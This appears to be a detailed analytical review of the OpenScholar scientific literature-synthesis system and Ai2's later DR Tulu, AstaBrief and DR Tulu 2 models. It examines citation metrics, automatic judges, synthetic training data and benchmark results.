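The rule about unnecessary citations can penalise citing good evidence. If passage 2 also reported that the surviving cells can form tumours, it would support the whole second sentence by itself. The citation of passage 3, which supports only the second half, would then count as unnecessary. Precision would fall to 0.5 and F1 to 0.57. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes this flaw and proposes scoring the separate claims within a sentence.

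A high F1 doesn't mean an answer is useful or even addresses the question. Gao and colleagues found that a system can get an almost perfect citation score by copying the top search result and citing it. The cited passage may also be wrong, in which case a faithful summary with a correct citation repeats the error.

### The automatic checker

Checking every citation by hand would take too long, so the team used AttrScore, a 3-billion-parameter language model trained for this task. AttrScore takes a sentence and a passage and assigns one of three labels. "Attributable" means the passage supports the sentence, "contradictory" means it conflicts with the sentence, and "extrapolatory" means it doesn't contain enough information to decide. The team left out sentences shorter than 50 characters because these are often headings.

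AttrScore makes a lot of mistakes. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) tested models of this type, and the version with 3 billion parameters chose the right label for about 75% of answers from real search engines but only 56% of simulated examples. It was particularly poor at recognising contradictions.

Most of AttrScore's mistakes make citations look better than they are. *AttributionBench* (2024) tested it on three unfamiliar sets of examples. On average, AttrScore wrongly accepted an unsupported claim in about 20% of cases and wrongly rejected a supported one in about 4%.

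Scoring each sentence separately has the opposite effect, because writers often describe a study over several sentences and cite it once. One expert who wrote answers for ScholarQABench took three sentences to describe a 2017 experiment on the Casimir force, a tiny attraction between surfaces in a vacuum, and put the citation at the end of the third. Readers would understand that the citation covers all three, but under the team's rules the first two count as unsupported. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that citations in neighbouring sentences often cover a sentence that has none, so their scores may be too low.

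It isn't clear which effect is larger. Checking a few hundred sentences by hand would give a good idea, but the team leaves detailed human analysis of citation accuracy to future work. Until then, the scores are more useful for comparing systems than for estimating how many of OpenScholar's sentences are well supported.

### The comparison with human experts

The preprint's abstract says that OpenScholar's citation accuracy is "on par with human experts", and the press release makes a similar claim. The evidence comes from 108 questions for which scientists had written answers with citations. The team used the same automatic checker to score the scientists' answers and the systems' answers.

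| Source of answers | Average length in words | Citations per answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 290 | 6.0 | 44.4 | 41.5 | 42.9 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 579 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 43.2 | 42.8 |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 716 | 9.8 | 38.0 | 37.1 | 37.5 |
| PaperQA2 | 167 | 3.1 | 53.1 | 42.2 | 47.2 |

OpenScholar-8B matched the experts on this measure. Its precision was 1.9 points lower and its recall 1.7 points higher, and with only 108 questions, differences that small could easily be due to chance. PaperQA2 had clearly higher precision than either, though its answers were short and cited few papers.

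OpenScholar-GPT-4o scored about five points lower than the experts on citation accuracy. Experts preferred its answers to human ones 70% of the time, compared with 51% for OpenScholar-8B. Readers of the press release could easily assume that one system had both the best preference rate and citations as accurate as an expert's.

A score of 43 is low for either experts or systems. The checker found full support for only about two in five of the experts' sentences, but the rest weren't necessarily wrong. The experts sometimes cited a study once for several sentences, and they may have left common knowledge uncited. They also had to copy out the paragraph that supported each citation, and if the checker used only that paragraph, it would have missed any evidence elsewhere in the paper.

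These habits probably lowered the experts' scores more than OpenScholar's, because OpenScholar's last pass adds citations to individual sentences. If so, the experts' citations were better than OpenScholar-8B's, even though the scores were equal.

OpenScholar-8B's answers were twice as long as the experts' and contained more than three times as many citations. At about the same precision, a reader checking every citation would have more work and would find more than three times as many failed citations.

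Other published rates of support are much higher than 43%. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports on a study in which one in nine claims lacked support, so about 89% were supported. The higher rate doesn't show that Google's summaries have better citations than OpenScholar or scientists, because studies divide text into claims differently and use different standards of support.

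The experts who compared the answers didn't check the citations systematically either. Asai and colleagues note that the experts may have paid more attention to the overall writing than to factual or citation accuracy. In one published example, the question was whether microcapsules can cross the blood-brain barrier, which keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain. OpenScholar-GPT-4o answered that alginate capsules 100 to 200 micrometres wide can get past it, and cited a paper about using small capsules to deliver gene products to the brains of rodents.

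A capsule of that size is at least ten times as wide as a brain capillary, so the researchers probably implanted them instead of sending them through the barrier. The paper is real and on a related subject, but it probably doesn't support the claim. The expert still preferred this answer to the human-written one and gave it full marks for relevance and coverage.

### Removing the citation check

Asai and colleagues also ran the pipeline without its last pass on the 100 computer science questions.

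| System | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar-8B | 51.3 | 47.9 |
| OpenScholar-8B without the citation check | 49.3 | 44.0 |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o without the citation check | 55.6 | 30.6 |

Citation F1 fell by 8.9 points for OpenScholar-GPT-4o, almost a quarter of its score, and by 3.9 points for OpenScholar-8B. The smaller model probably left out fewer citations because it was trained on finished answers selected partly for accurate citations. Its drop is small enough that some of it could be due to chance.

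Correctness fell by about two points in both cases. The step mainly adds citations, and the correctness score for these questions gives some credit for citations and quoted evidence, so the drop may reflect the missing citations rather than worse scientific content.

Without the citation check, GPT-4o's citation score was about the same as the 31.1 it got when it answered in one step from retrieved passages. Removing the feedback loop instead lowered the score to almost the same level. The two steps may depend on each other, with the citation check making sure that the answer cites the passages the feedback loop found.

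The last pass is worth keeping with GPT-4o because it takes only one more run of the generator. Its weakness, as with self-feedback, is that the generator checks its own work. Shin and colleagues had a language model verify references through a series of separate questions, and it caught 60 of the 62 faulty references in a set of 270, which suggests that a dedicated check can work well. But their test mostly measured whether a reference led to the right article, which is easier to judge than whether a passage supports a sentence.

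Gao and colleagues used a separate checker to judge whether citations supported the text. They had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one the checker scored highest for citation recall. Average recall rose from 73.6% to 84.8%. Some improvement was inevitable because the same checker chose and scored the answers, but human raters also rated the citations as better. OpenScholar could use a similar checker to choose between drafts or to mark sentences that still lack support in the final answer.

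## How the 8-billion-parameter model was trained

The pipeline already worked with GPT-4o, but Asai and colleagues also wanted a generator that other researchers could run themselves at low cost. They estimate that answering a computer science question costs about 0.3 cents with OpenScholar-8B and 5 cents with OpenScholar-GPT-4o.

The main obstacle was a lack of training data. The generator needed examples of broad questions with well-cited answers, but most existing data for scientific language models covered tasks that involve a single paper and no search. Having scientists write new examples would have been slow. The experts who wrote answers for ScholarQABench took an average of 56 minutes per answer, so 10,000 answers would take more than 9,000 hours. The team instead used synthetic examples written by a language model.

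### Making examples with the pipeline

That model was Llama 3.1 70B, the larger relative of the model the team wanted to train. The process had four steps:

1. The team sampled 1 million abstracts from peS2o and looked up details such as each paper's year and citation count.
2. From these, it randomly chose 10,000 papers that came out after 2017.
3. Llama 3.1 70B received each abstract and wrote questions that might take several papers to answer.
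4. The full OpenScholar pipeline answered the questions, with Llama 3.1 70B as the generator. The team saved the drafts and comments as well as the final answers.

Asai and colleagues also describe the first step as selecting the most-cited papers, which may have favoured well-known work. Every question came from an abstract in peS2o, so the datastore always held at least one relevant paper. The examples therefore probably gave the model little practice with questions the datastore can't answer.

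Each run of the pipeline produced three kinds of example:

| Skill | What the model receives | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | The question, x | The finished answer, y |
| Criticising | The first draft, y₀ | The list of comments, F |
| Revising | A draft, yₜ₋₁, and one comment, fₜ | The next draft, yₜ |

For the colon cancer draft that covered only IL-6, one training example would pair the draft with its three comments, and another would pair the draft and the first comment with the revised draft that adds DNA damage. Asai and colleagues found that including these intermediate steps helped small models write more effective feedback.

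The answering examples skip these steps, so that the small model depends less on the feedback loop.

The training itself is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts. For a target text made up of tokens w₁ to w_n, the standard loss is:

L = −Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | input, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each token in the example, given the input and the tokens before it. It doesn't measure whether the example is good, so the quality of the examples matters a great deal. If an answer cites passage 4 for a claim that only passage 7 supports, training makes the model more likely to produce that wrong citation.

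### The two filters

Synthetic answers can contain invented facts and repetition, so Asai and colleagues filtered them twice. Llama 3.1 70B chose between each answer's first draft and its final version. It then scored the chosen version on a five-point scale, once for organisation and once for factual and citation accuracy. The team kept only answers that scored at least 4.5 on both.

The weakness of both filters is that Llama 3.1 70B evaluated its own output, and language models tend to favour their own writing. Asai and colleagues cite research on this bias to explain why they had experts write the reference answers for ScholarQABench, but they accepted the risk for the training data. The filters were probably better at removing repetitive or badly organised answers than at catching factual errors.

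The team could have selected the training data with AttrScore, an independent model that checks citations in the benchmark. But OpenScholar-8B might then have learned to pass AttrScore's checks in particular, which would have made its benchmark scores harder to trust.

### The mixture and the settings

Half of the training data came from Tulu, a general collection of instructions and responses. Developers often include such data so that a model keeps its ordinary abilities while it learns a specialised task. The scientific half combined examples from the pipeline with SciRIFF, a collection of tasks based on research papers, and synthetic fact-checking and yes-or-no questions. The team created these synthetic questions using the 100,000 most-cited papers in its sample. It removed PubMedQA, SciFact and QASA from the existing collections because ScholarQABench uses them as tests.

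The training data totaled 130,135 examples. Asai and colleagues write "13k" in the notes to their code, probably a typo for "130k". If each abstract produced one question, and each question produced the maximum of five examples (one answer, one set of comments and three revisions), the pipeline supplied at most 50,000 examples, or 38% of the total. The filters would have reduced that number.

| Setting | Value |
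|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Passes through the data | 2 |
| Maximum length of an example | 10,000 tokens |
| Examples per batch | 1, with two batches combined for each update |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 (probably) |
| Hardware | 8 Nvidia A100 processors |

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. Asai and colleagues list two rates, 0.000005 and 0.0001, for "both models" but name only the 8-billion-parameter model, so that model presumably used the first rate. If all eight processors worked on different examples, each update used 16 examples and training took about 16,000 updates. Many university groups could afford a run of this size.

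The length limit is tight for revisions, since ten passages take up about 3,400 tokens and the old and new drafts can take up 3,000 each. The limit may also help explain why the trained model can handle about 20 passages, since 20 passages and a long answer come to almost 10,000 tokens.

### How much the training helps

To measure the effect of the training, Asai and colleagues ran the original Llama 3.1 8B in the same pipeline on the 100 computer science questions. They also reported results for simpler set-ups, so readers can compare the training's contribution with the pipeline's.

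| Generator and set-up | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B from memory | 41.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one answer from retrieved passages | 46.7 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B in the full pipeline | 49.4 | 42.3 |
| OpenScholar-8B in the full pipeline | 51.3 | 47.9 |

Training the generator raised correctness by 1.9 points and citation F1 by 5.6 points. These increases were about a fifth of the total gain in correctness over Llama 3.1 8B alone and an eighth of the gain in citation F1. The rest came from the pipeline, which also depends on training because the team had adapted its retriever and reranker to scientific papers.

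These shares are approximate because they depend on the order in which the parts are added. The feedback loop, for example, does almost nothing for the trained model but might help the untrained one. The gain in correctness is small enough to be due to chance, so the gain in citation F1 is better evidence that the training worked.

Asai and colleagues call the difference significant and describe training on specialised data as key to building efficient models for a particular task. Their figures support the more modest conclusion that someone with a limited budget would gain more from good retrieval and ranking than from training a new generator, at least on questions like these.

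On the same questions, the training brings the small model close to Llama 3.1 70B, which wrote its training examples. In the full pipeline, the larger model scored 52.5 for correctness and 45.9 for citation F1, at about three times the cost. On the benchmark's three other sets of questions that need several papers, however, its citation F1 was 5 to 12 points higher than OpenScholar-8B's. The smaller model also has less scientific knowledge and follows instructions less reliably, and Asai and colleagues warn that its answers are particularly likely to contain factual errors or unsupported statements.

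### DR Tulu

Ai2's later open models have the same size or smaller, but their training differs a lot:

| Model | Starting model | Training material | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar-8B (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | 130,000 examples | Supervised fine-tuning |
| DR Tulu (2025) | Qwen3-8B | 16,000 worked examples, then about 9,000 questions | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning |
| AstaBrief (2026) | Qwen3-8B | 39,500 examples, then 6,600 pairs of reports | Supervised fine-tuning, then preference training |
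| DR Tulu 2 (2026) | Qwen3.5-4B | Questions in simulated search environments | Reinforcement learning |

Ordinary software controls the order of the steps in OpenScholar, whereas DR Tulu itself selects whether to reason, use a search tool, write its answer or add a citation at each step. Its tools include a web search, a browser and Semantic Scholar's full-text search.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) first had GPT-5 demonstrate the task. Some of the questions were ones people had asked OpenScholar, so its public demo helped supply the realistic data that the team had lacked in 2024. The team trained DR Tulu on these demonstrations and then used reinforcement learning. The model attempted each question several times, a language model scored the attempts, and the training made the behaviour behind the better answers more likely.

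The score came from a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question:

S = Σₖ wₖjₖ ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and jₖ is the judge's verdict of 0, 0.5 or 1. A rubric for the colon cancer question might give a weight of 2 to covering several mechanisms, 1 to separating findings in mice from findings in patients, and −1 to copying passages word for word. An answer that covers the mechanisms, partly separates the findings and copies passages would score (2 + 0.5 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.5. Without the copying, it would score 0.83.

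A fixed rubric becomes less useful as the model improves, because a criterion that every answer meets can't separate good answers from bad ones. Shao and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 compare the model's latest answers during training and write new criteria, including negative ones that penalized tricks such as copying text to get a high citation score. The system dropped criteria on which all the answers scored the same.

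They tested the model at each stage on ScholarQA-CS2, the successor to ScholarQABench's computer science questions, and on three other benchmarks:

| System | ScholarQA-CS2 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the same search tools | 57.2 | 31.9 |
| DR Tulu after supervised fine-tuning | 72.3 | 53.9 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 65.6 |
| ScholarQA with Claude Sonnet | 87.7 | 57.7 |
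| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 64.9 |

Training raised the ScholarQA-CS2 score by 31 points, compared with the 1.9 points of correctness that OpenScholar-8B gained. The tests are different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the difference may be so large because a fixed pipeline makes even an untrained model search and revise at the right times, whereas an agent has to learn when to do so.

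DR Tulu's lead over OpenAI's system in average score is too small to mean much, especially because some of the competing scores came from other researchers or from samples of 100 questions. On 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro found more of the facts that experts wanted than DR Tulu did.

In one experiment, Shao and colleagues replaced the specific criteria with a general prompt about quality. After 500 training steps, scores had fallen on three of the four benchmarks and the average had barely changed. In another experiment, criteria based on a search for each question raised the average by 2 points. OpenScholar's filters also used general criteria, though only to select examples.

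In the other experiment, Shao and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, write the criteria and judge the answers. After 1,000 steps, the average score had risen from 53.9 to 58.3, compared with 59.6 when GPT models did this work. A model can apparently learn a lot from a judge no stronger than itself, at least when the criteria are specific to the question.

Reinforcement learning took 27,000 hours of processor time, about 200 times as much as the supervised fine-tuning.

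### AstaBrief

AstaBrief, which Ai2 released in October 2026, returns to a simpler design in which a separate search supplies the excerpts and the model writes the whole report in one go, without ScholarQA's quote extraction and outlining. PyTorchKR's *AstaBrief, Ai2가 공개한, 과학 문헌 인용 보고서를 Claude 기반 모드보다 3.5배 빠르게* (2026), a Korean developer forum's account of the release, reports that Ai2 considered reinforcement learning but rejected it as unstable and expensive. The team instead spent most of its time choosing and filtering examples.

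After supervised fine-tuning, AstaBrief was trained on pairs of reports on the same question using direct preference optimization. This method raises the probability of the preferred report relative to the other, without needing the model to write new reports during training. According to Ai2's *AstaBrief-8B*, seven models wrote the reports, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 judged each pair, and the team kept only pairs on which both judges agreed. The team also found 95% agreement between the judges and human preferences.

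Using two judges is a clear improvement on OpenScholar's filters, where one model wrote and judged everything. The judges weren't fully independent, because both had also written some of the reports, but an error now had to get past two different models.

According to PyTorchKR, AstaBrief takes an average of 51.1 seconds per report in Asta, including the search, compared with 178.5 seconds for the platform's Claude-based mode. On ScholarQA-CS2, AstaBrief scored about the same as that mode and DR Tulu. On DeepScholarBench, a test from outside Ai2, it had the lowest average of the three, and its citation precision was 45, compared with 61 for the Claude-based mode and 63 for DR Tulu. The outside test deserves more weight because Ai2 built both AstaBrief and ScholarQA-CS2. For a researcher who plans to check the references, the two minutes saved may not make up for the weaker citations.

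Most of the training and testing took place in 2025, and Ai2 hasn't repeated the full comparison with current commercial models. The standard prompt still gives the year as 2025, which could cause AstaBrief to misjudge which work is recent. As in ScholarQA, the model may also add facts from its training under the label "LLM Memory".

AstaBrief's main advantage may be privacy. An institution can run the model on its own computers, so researchers don't have to send questions about unpublished work to an outside company.

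### DR Tulu 2

Training agents on the live web is expensive. Ai2 puts the search fees for the original DR Tulu at about $5,000 per training run, and a run can involve roughly 10 million searches. Rate limits on the search services can also leave expensive processors idle.

DR Tulu 2, released on 1 December 2026, avoids this by practising offline. Chen, Faria and colleagues, in *DR Tulu 2*, describe a framework called DR-Anything that builds the practice material in three steps:

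1. A research agent explores a collection of documents, starting from as few as 100 names, questions or other seeds.
2. It uses what it finds to write questions and a way of checking the answers.
3. The framework predicts what an agent would search for, downloads matching web pages once and stores them locally.

The team built three such environments, one each for the general web, finance and scientific literature. Search fees fell from $4,548 to $17.52, and the average time each attempt spent waiting for searches fell from 186 seconds to 0.8 seconds. When Chen and colleagues tested the agents on the live web, those trained in simulation did at least as well as those trained with live search.

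The finished DR Tulu 2 model has 4 billion parameters, half as many as OpenScholar-8B, and learned without demonstrations from a larger model. It averaged 49.3 on ten benchmarks, against 39.6 for the best earlier open research agent, and came within 0.9 points of Qwen3.5-397B, a model almost 100 times its size. The benchmarks cover the web and finance as well as science, so the average doesn't measure how well DR Tulu 2 writes literature reviews. It also can't be compared with DR Tulu's 65.6, which was scored on a different set.

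In one study, agents trained with a weaker retriever searched more persistently and later did better on the live web than agents trained with a stronger one. OpenScholar-8B was trained on examples built on passages that the pipeline had already ranked, so it may have had little training in handling poor search results.

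## How answers score on ScholarQABench

ScholarQABench has seven datasets, one of which is the set of 100 computer science questions that the team used to test each part of the pipeline. Three come from earlier research and contain questions about single papers. Asai and colleagues built the other four, whose questions usually require several papers to answer.

| Dataset | Field | Size | Who wrote it | What the team scores |
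|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Biomedicine | 208 claims | Experts (earlier dataset) | True-or-false accuracy, citations |
| PubMedQA | Biomedicine | 843 questions | Experts labelled the answers (earlier dataset) | Yes-or-no accuracy, citations |
| QASA | AI and machine learning | 1,375 questions | Earlier dataset | Overlap with a reference answer, citations |
| ScholarQA-CS | Computer science | 100 questions | Researchers with PhDs | Correctness, citations |
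| ScholarQA-Bio | Biomedicine | 1,451 questions | Researchers with PhDs | Citations |
| ScholarQA-Neuro | Neuroscience | 1,308 questions | Researchers with PhDs | Citations |
| ScholarQA-Multi | Computer science, physics, biomedicine | 108 questions with answers | PhD students and scientists with PhDs | Citations, writing quality, experts' opinions |

SciFact originally came with 5,000 abstracts to search, and each PubMedQA question came with the abstract that answers it. ScholarQABench leaves these out, so a system has to find the evidence in the whole literature. It also drops every item labeled "maybe" or "not enough information". This simplifies scoring, but it removes the cases where a careful system should avoid committing to an answer, and random guessing would get about half of the remaining items right.

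For ScholarQA-Bio and ScholarQA-Neuro, six experts picked papers in their own areas and wrote questions that the papers' authors might have had during the research. They didn't have to check that an answer exists, because realistic questions sometimes have none. These two sets contain 2,759 of the 2,967 new questions, or 93%, and have no reference answers, so the team can score only the citations. That leaves 208 new questions for testing content.

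The preprint's abstract also mentions 208 long answers by experts. ScholarQA-Multi has only 108, so the figure apparently includes the lists of expected points for the 100 computer science questions.

### How the correctness score works

ScholarQABench measures correctness differently depending on the dataset. For SciFact and PubMedQA, it uses the percentage of correct labels. For QASA, it uses ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and a reference answer, even if other words come in between. Asai and colleagues followed QASA's creators in using ROUGE-L, but note that such measures agree poorly with people's judgements of long answers.

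ScholarQA-CS has a more elaborate score. After an expert wrote a question, other experts listed the points that a good answer should contain, called key ingredients, and marked each as a must-have or a nice-to-have. The average question has 4.4 ingredients, with quotes from sources to support them. A version of GPT-4o then grades each answer:

score = 0.4 × general qualities + 0.6 × key ingredients

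The general qualities are length, level of expertise, citations, and excerpts quoted from the sources. For the second part, the judge scores each ingredient from 0 to 1, and must-have ingredients count double.

One example in the team's instructions asks for a definition of transformers and state space models, two designs for the networks inside language models. Suppose a question asks how they compare. The rest of this list and all the scores are invented:

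| Ingredient | Type | Weight | Judge's score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defines both designs and their differences | Must-have | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Compares their speed on long texts | Must-have | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Mentions designs that combine the two | Nice-to-have | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Describes their history | Nice-to-have | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The answer earns 4 of a possible 6 points, or 0.67. For simplicity, let the four general qualities count equally, with scores of 1.0 for length, 0.8 for expertise, 1.0 for citations and 0.0 for excerpts. Their average is 0.70, and the total is:

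0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.68, or 68 out of 100

Deleting only the citations lowers the general part to 0.45 and the total to 58. To regain those ten points, the answer would have to cover the second must-have fully.

The result also depends on who writes the list. For ten questions, two experts each wrote one, and the team used both lists to score answers from four AI services. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement. Without the general qualities, which are the same for both lists, the correlation was 0.60. The lower figure better reflects how far the experts agreed, and suggests that a different expert's list would sometimes rank the same answers differently. Neither figure is precise, because each question's correlation comes from only four answers.

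### The main results

The next table gives the preprint's results on the four new datasets. All OpenScholar figures come from the older, smaller version 2 of the datastore. Citation F1 measures how well the citations support an answer's sentences.

| System | Correctness, CS | Citation F1, CS | Citation F1, Multi | Citation F1, Bio | Citation F1, Neuro | Cost per CS question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
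| GPT-4o alone | 45.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | $0.006 |
| GPT-4o, one answer from retrieved passages | 52.4 | 31.1 | 31.5 | 36.3 | 21.9 | $0.01 |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 | 37.5 | 51.5 | 43.5 | $0.05 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 51.1 | 47.9 | 42.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | $0.003 |
| OpenScholar with Llama 3.1 70B | 52.5 | 45.9 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 63.1 | $0.01 |
| PaperQA2 | 45.6 | 48.0 | 47.2 | 56.7 | 56.0 | $0.30 to $2.30 |
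| Perplexity Pro | 40.0 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | $0.002 |

OpenScholar-8B scores 51.1, compared with 45.0 for GPT-4o and 45.6 for PaperQA2. The press release from Nature Asia reports these leads as 6.1% and 5.5%, but they are differences in points. As percentages of the rivals' scores, the leads would be about 14% and 12%. The preprint's abstract gives 5% over GPT-4o and 7% over PaperQA2, which don't match the preprint's own table. OpenScholar-8B's score in the table also differs slightly from the 51.3 it gets in the preprint's tests that remove parts of the system.

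OpenScholar-GPT-4o leads GPT-4o alone by a much larger margin, 12.7 points. Giving GPT-4o the retrieved passages and asking for one answer accounts for 7.4 of those points, and using the full pipeline adds the other 5.3.

The table has no margins of error, but *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) later tested OpenScholar-8B on a different set of 100 computer science questions and reported a margin of 2.6 points either way. If the margin is similar here, the leads of 5.5 and 6.1 points are probably too large to be due to the choice of questions.

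### Where OpenScholar did no better

PaperQA2 scores higher than OpenScholar-8B in citation F1 on three of the four datasets, by 0.1 points in computer science, 4.4 on ScholarQA-Multi and 5.9 in biomedicine. OpenScholar-8B leads by 0.8 in neuroscience. Asai wrote in the launch post that the 8-billion-parameter model "sets the state of the art on factuality and citation accuracy", but the claim about citation accuracy doesn't fit these figures.

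OpenScholar-8B also scored slightly lower for correctness than GPT-4o with retrieved passages and no feedback loop (51.1 against 52.4). But its citations were better and it cost less.

The results for questions about single papers are mixed too:

| System | PubMedQA, % correct | SciFact, % correct | QASA, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 65.8 | 77.8 | 21.2 |
| GPT-4o, one answer from retrieved passages | 75.1 | 79.3 | 18.3 |
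| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 74.8 | 81.3 | 18.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 61.5 | 66.8 | 14.3 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 76.4 | 76.0 | 23.0 |

On PubMedQA, retrieval helped GPT-4o a lot, but the rest of the pipeline added nothing. On SciFact, GPT-4o alone scored 1.8 points higher than OpenScholar-8B, a difference of only about four claims.

On QASA, GPT-4o scored 2.5 points higher from memory than with the pipeline. OpenScholar-8B scored well above Llama 3.1 8B, so retrieval can't be harmful in general on these questions. GPT-4o's drop may be partly due to the measure, which compares an answer's wording with the reference. A longer answer that draws on several papers can be better and still share less of that wording. Each question also concerns one particular paper, which the pipeline has to find first, and passages from similar papers could mislead the model. The lower score is therefore weak evidence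 that the answers got worse.

### What an answer costs

OpenScholar-8B costs about 0.3 cents per question. PaperQA2 costs at least 30 cents, about 100 times as much, and at its highest price it costs almost 800 times as much. PaperQA2 uses GPT-4o to rank and summarise papers as well as to write, and its cost rises with the number of PDF files it processes.

The cost estimate for OpenScholar-8B uses the prices that Together.ai, a hosting company, charges to run models of that size, so it seems to leave out the large server that the datastore needs. The omission matters little for a service whose thousands of users share the server, but a single laboratory with a few dozen questions could easily pay more for searching the datastore than for writing the answers.

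The team calculated Perplexity Pro's even lower cost of 0.2 cents per question by dividing the $20 monthly fee by 9,000, the most questions a subscriber can ask in a month. Someone who asks 100 questions a month pays 20 cents for each.

### PaperQA2 and Perplexity Pro as rivals

The lack of paywalled papers may have lowered PaperQA2's scores, but Asai and colleagues did give it PDFs of the papers that OpenScholar's search and Semantic Scholar found. The comparison therefore mostly tests how well each system selects from similar papers and writes about them.

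PaperQA2's short answers probably also lowered its score. Its answers to ScholarQA-Multi questions were less than a third as long as OpenScholar-8B's, and a short answer has less room for the points on an expert's list.

Singh and colleagues later ran PaperQA2 on the computer science questions with their own search, and it scored 51.4. OpenScholar-GPT-4o scored 53.5 in the same test, a lead of 2.1 points, compared with 12.1 in the preprint. The search may have helped PaperQA2 by finding better papers, but the grading also accounts for some of the change, because OpenScholar's score fell by 4.2 points when Singh and colleagues graded it again.

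The comparison with Perplexity Pro is the weakest of the three. Perplexity's search product had no API, so the team used software to collect answers from the website, but couldn't recover the citation information. Because the correctness score gives credit for citations and excerpts, Perplexity may have lost points because the saved answers lacked material that its users could see. It came last with 40.0, below Llama 3.1 8B answering from memory, which scored 41.9. Yet on ScholarQA-Multi, where an automatic judge rated the writing from 1 to 5, Perplexity got 4.15 and OpenScholar-8B got 4.12.

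### Credit for citations and excerpts

Asai and colleagues acknowledge that systems without citations or excerpts tend to get low correctness scores even when they do well on the other criteria. They also say they chose the weights by judgement. Two systems with the same scientific content can differ by several points on correctness, so the score does not measure content alone, despite its name.

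Singh and colleagues published the score for the experts' ingredients separately, which shows how much this matters:

| System | Experts' ingredients | Total |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 from memory | 63.2 | 56.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B from memory | 52.4 | 48.6 |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 49.3 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B from memory | 48.8 | 47.3 |
| PaperQA2 | 38.7 | 51.4 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 38.7 | 52.8 |

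OpenScholar-GPT-4o beat Llama 3.1 8B by 6.2 points in total but by only 0.5 on the ingredients. The ingredients have a weight of 60%, so they account for 0.3 points of the lead, and the general qualities account for the other 5.9. Llama 3.1 70B covered more of the experts' ingredients from memory than OpenScholar-GPT-4o did with its searches.

Searching may still improve content. The language models may have covered many points because their answers were long and general, and readers may be unable to confirm a point from memory even when it is right. Singh and colleagues also didn't test GPT-4o alone or OpenScholar-8B, so nobody can divide the published 6.1-point lead in the same way. But that lead is better evidence that OpenScholar-8B gives well-sourced answers than that it knows or finds more science than GPT-4o.

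Asai and colleagues found that the experts' lists often included background, elaboration and challenges that the question didn't strictly require. Language models are good at producing this kind of text, and a developer could raise a system's score by prompting it to include more of it, without improving the answer.

### AI answers in the making of the lists

The experts who listed the ingredients began by searching the literature without AI for about 40 minutes. They then received answers to the same question from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Perplexity Pro and an unpublished prototype built on Claude 3.5. They spent another 20 to 50 minutes reading these answers and could add, change or delete ingredients.

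The team used experts so that the scores wouldn't favour any family of language models. This only partly works, because an expert who borrows a point from GPT-4o's answer makes GPT-4o's later answers look better. However, the AI answers may have reminded experts of points they had missed, and the team shuffled the order of those answers.

Any resulting bias should work against OpenScholar-8B, because two of its rivals were among the four services and it was not. OpenScholar-8B's published leads could therefore be slightly too small. The bias may also have helped OpenScholar-GPT-4o, along with GPT-4o.

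### How reliable the automatic judges are

The grades a language model gives can change when its developer updates it. Singh and colleagues graded the same answers with two versions of GPT-4o, released in August and November 2024. OpenScholar-GPT-4o scored 53.5 with the older judge and 59.9 with the newer one. That 6.4-point difference is larger than OpenScholar-8B's published lead over GPT-4o. The systems ranked about the same with both judges, so comparisons within one test are still useful, but scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same judge.

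The judge of writing quality is a separate model called Prometheus, which compares each answer on ScholarQA-Multi with the expert's and rates its organisation, coverage and relevance from 1 to 5. OpenScholar-GPT-4o averaged 4.51 and GPT-4o alone 4.01. But when Asai and colleagues compared Prometheus's ratings with those of human experts, the agreement was poor:

| Quality | Same rating, OpenScholar-GPT-4o | Correlation | Same rating, OpenScholar-8B | Correlation |
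|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 49% | 0.21 | 47% | 0.34 |
| Coverage | 52% | 0.10 | 48% | 0.15 |
| Relevance | 36% | −0.01 | 53% | −0.20 |

For relevance, Prometheus's ratings contain essentially no information about which answers the experts found more relevant.

Asai and colleagues reply that most disagreements are between neighbouring ratings, such as 4 and 5, and that Prometheus rarely rates a good answer as bad or vice versa. They add that its average ratings are close to the experts' and mostly rank the systems in the same order. This is a reasonable defence of the averages, since random errors on individual answers tend to cancel out. Low correlations are also more likely when almost every rating is a 4 or a 5.

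Some of the automatic judges' errors aren't random. Human experts gave GPT-4o alone 4.63 for organisation, higher than OpenScholar-GPT-4o, while Prometheus, an automatic judge, gave it 4.06, lower than OpenScholar-GPT-4o. The team also found that automatic judges rated overall usefulness too generously, and left that rating to people.

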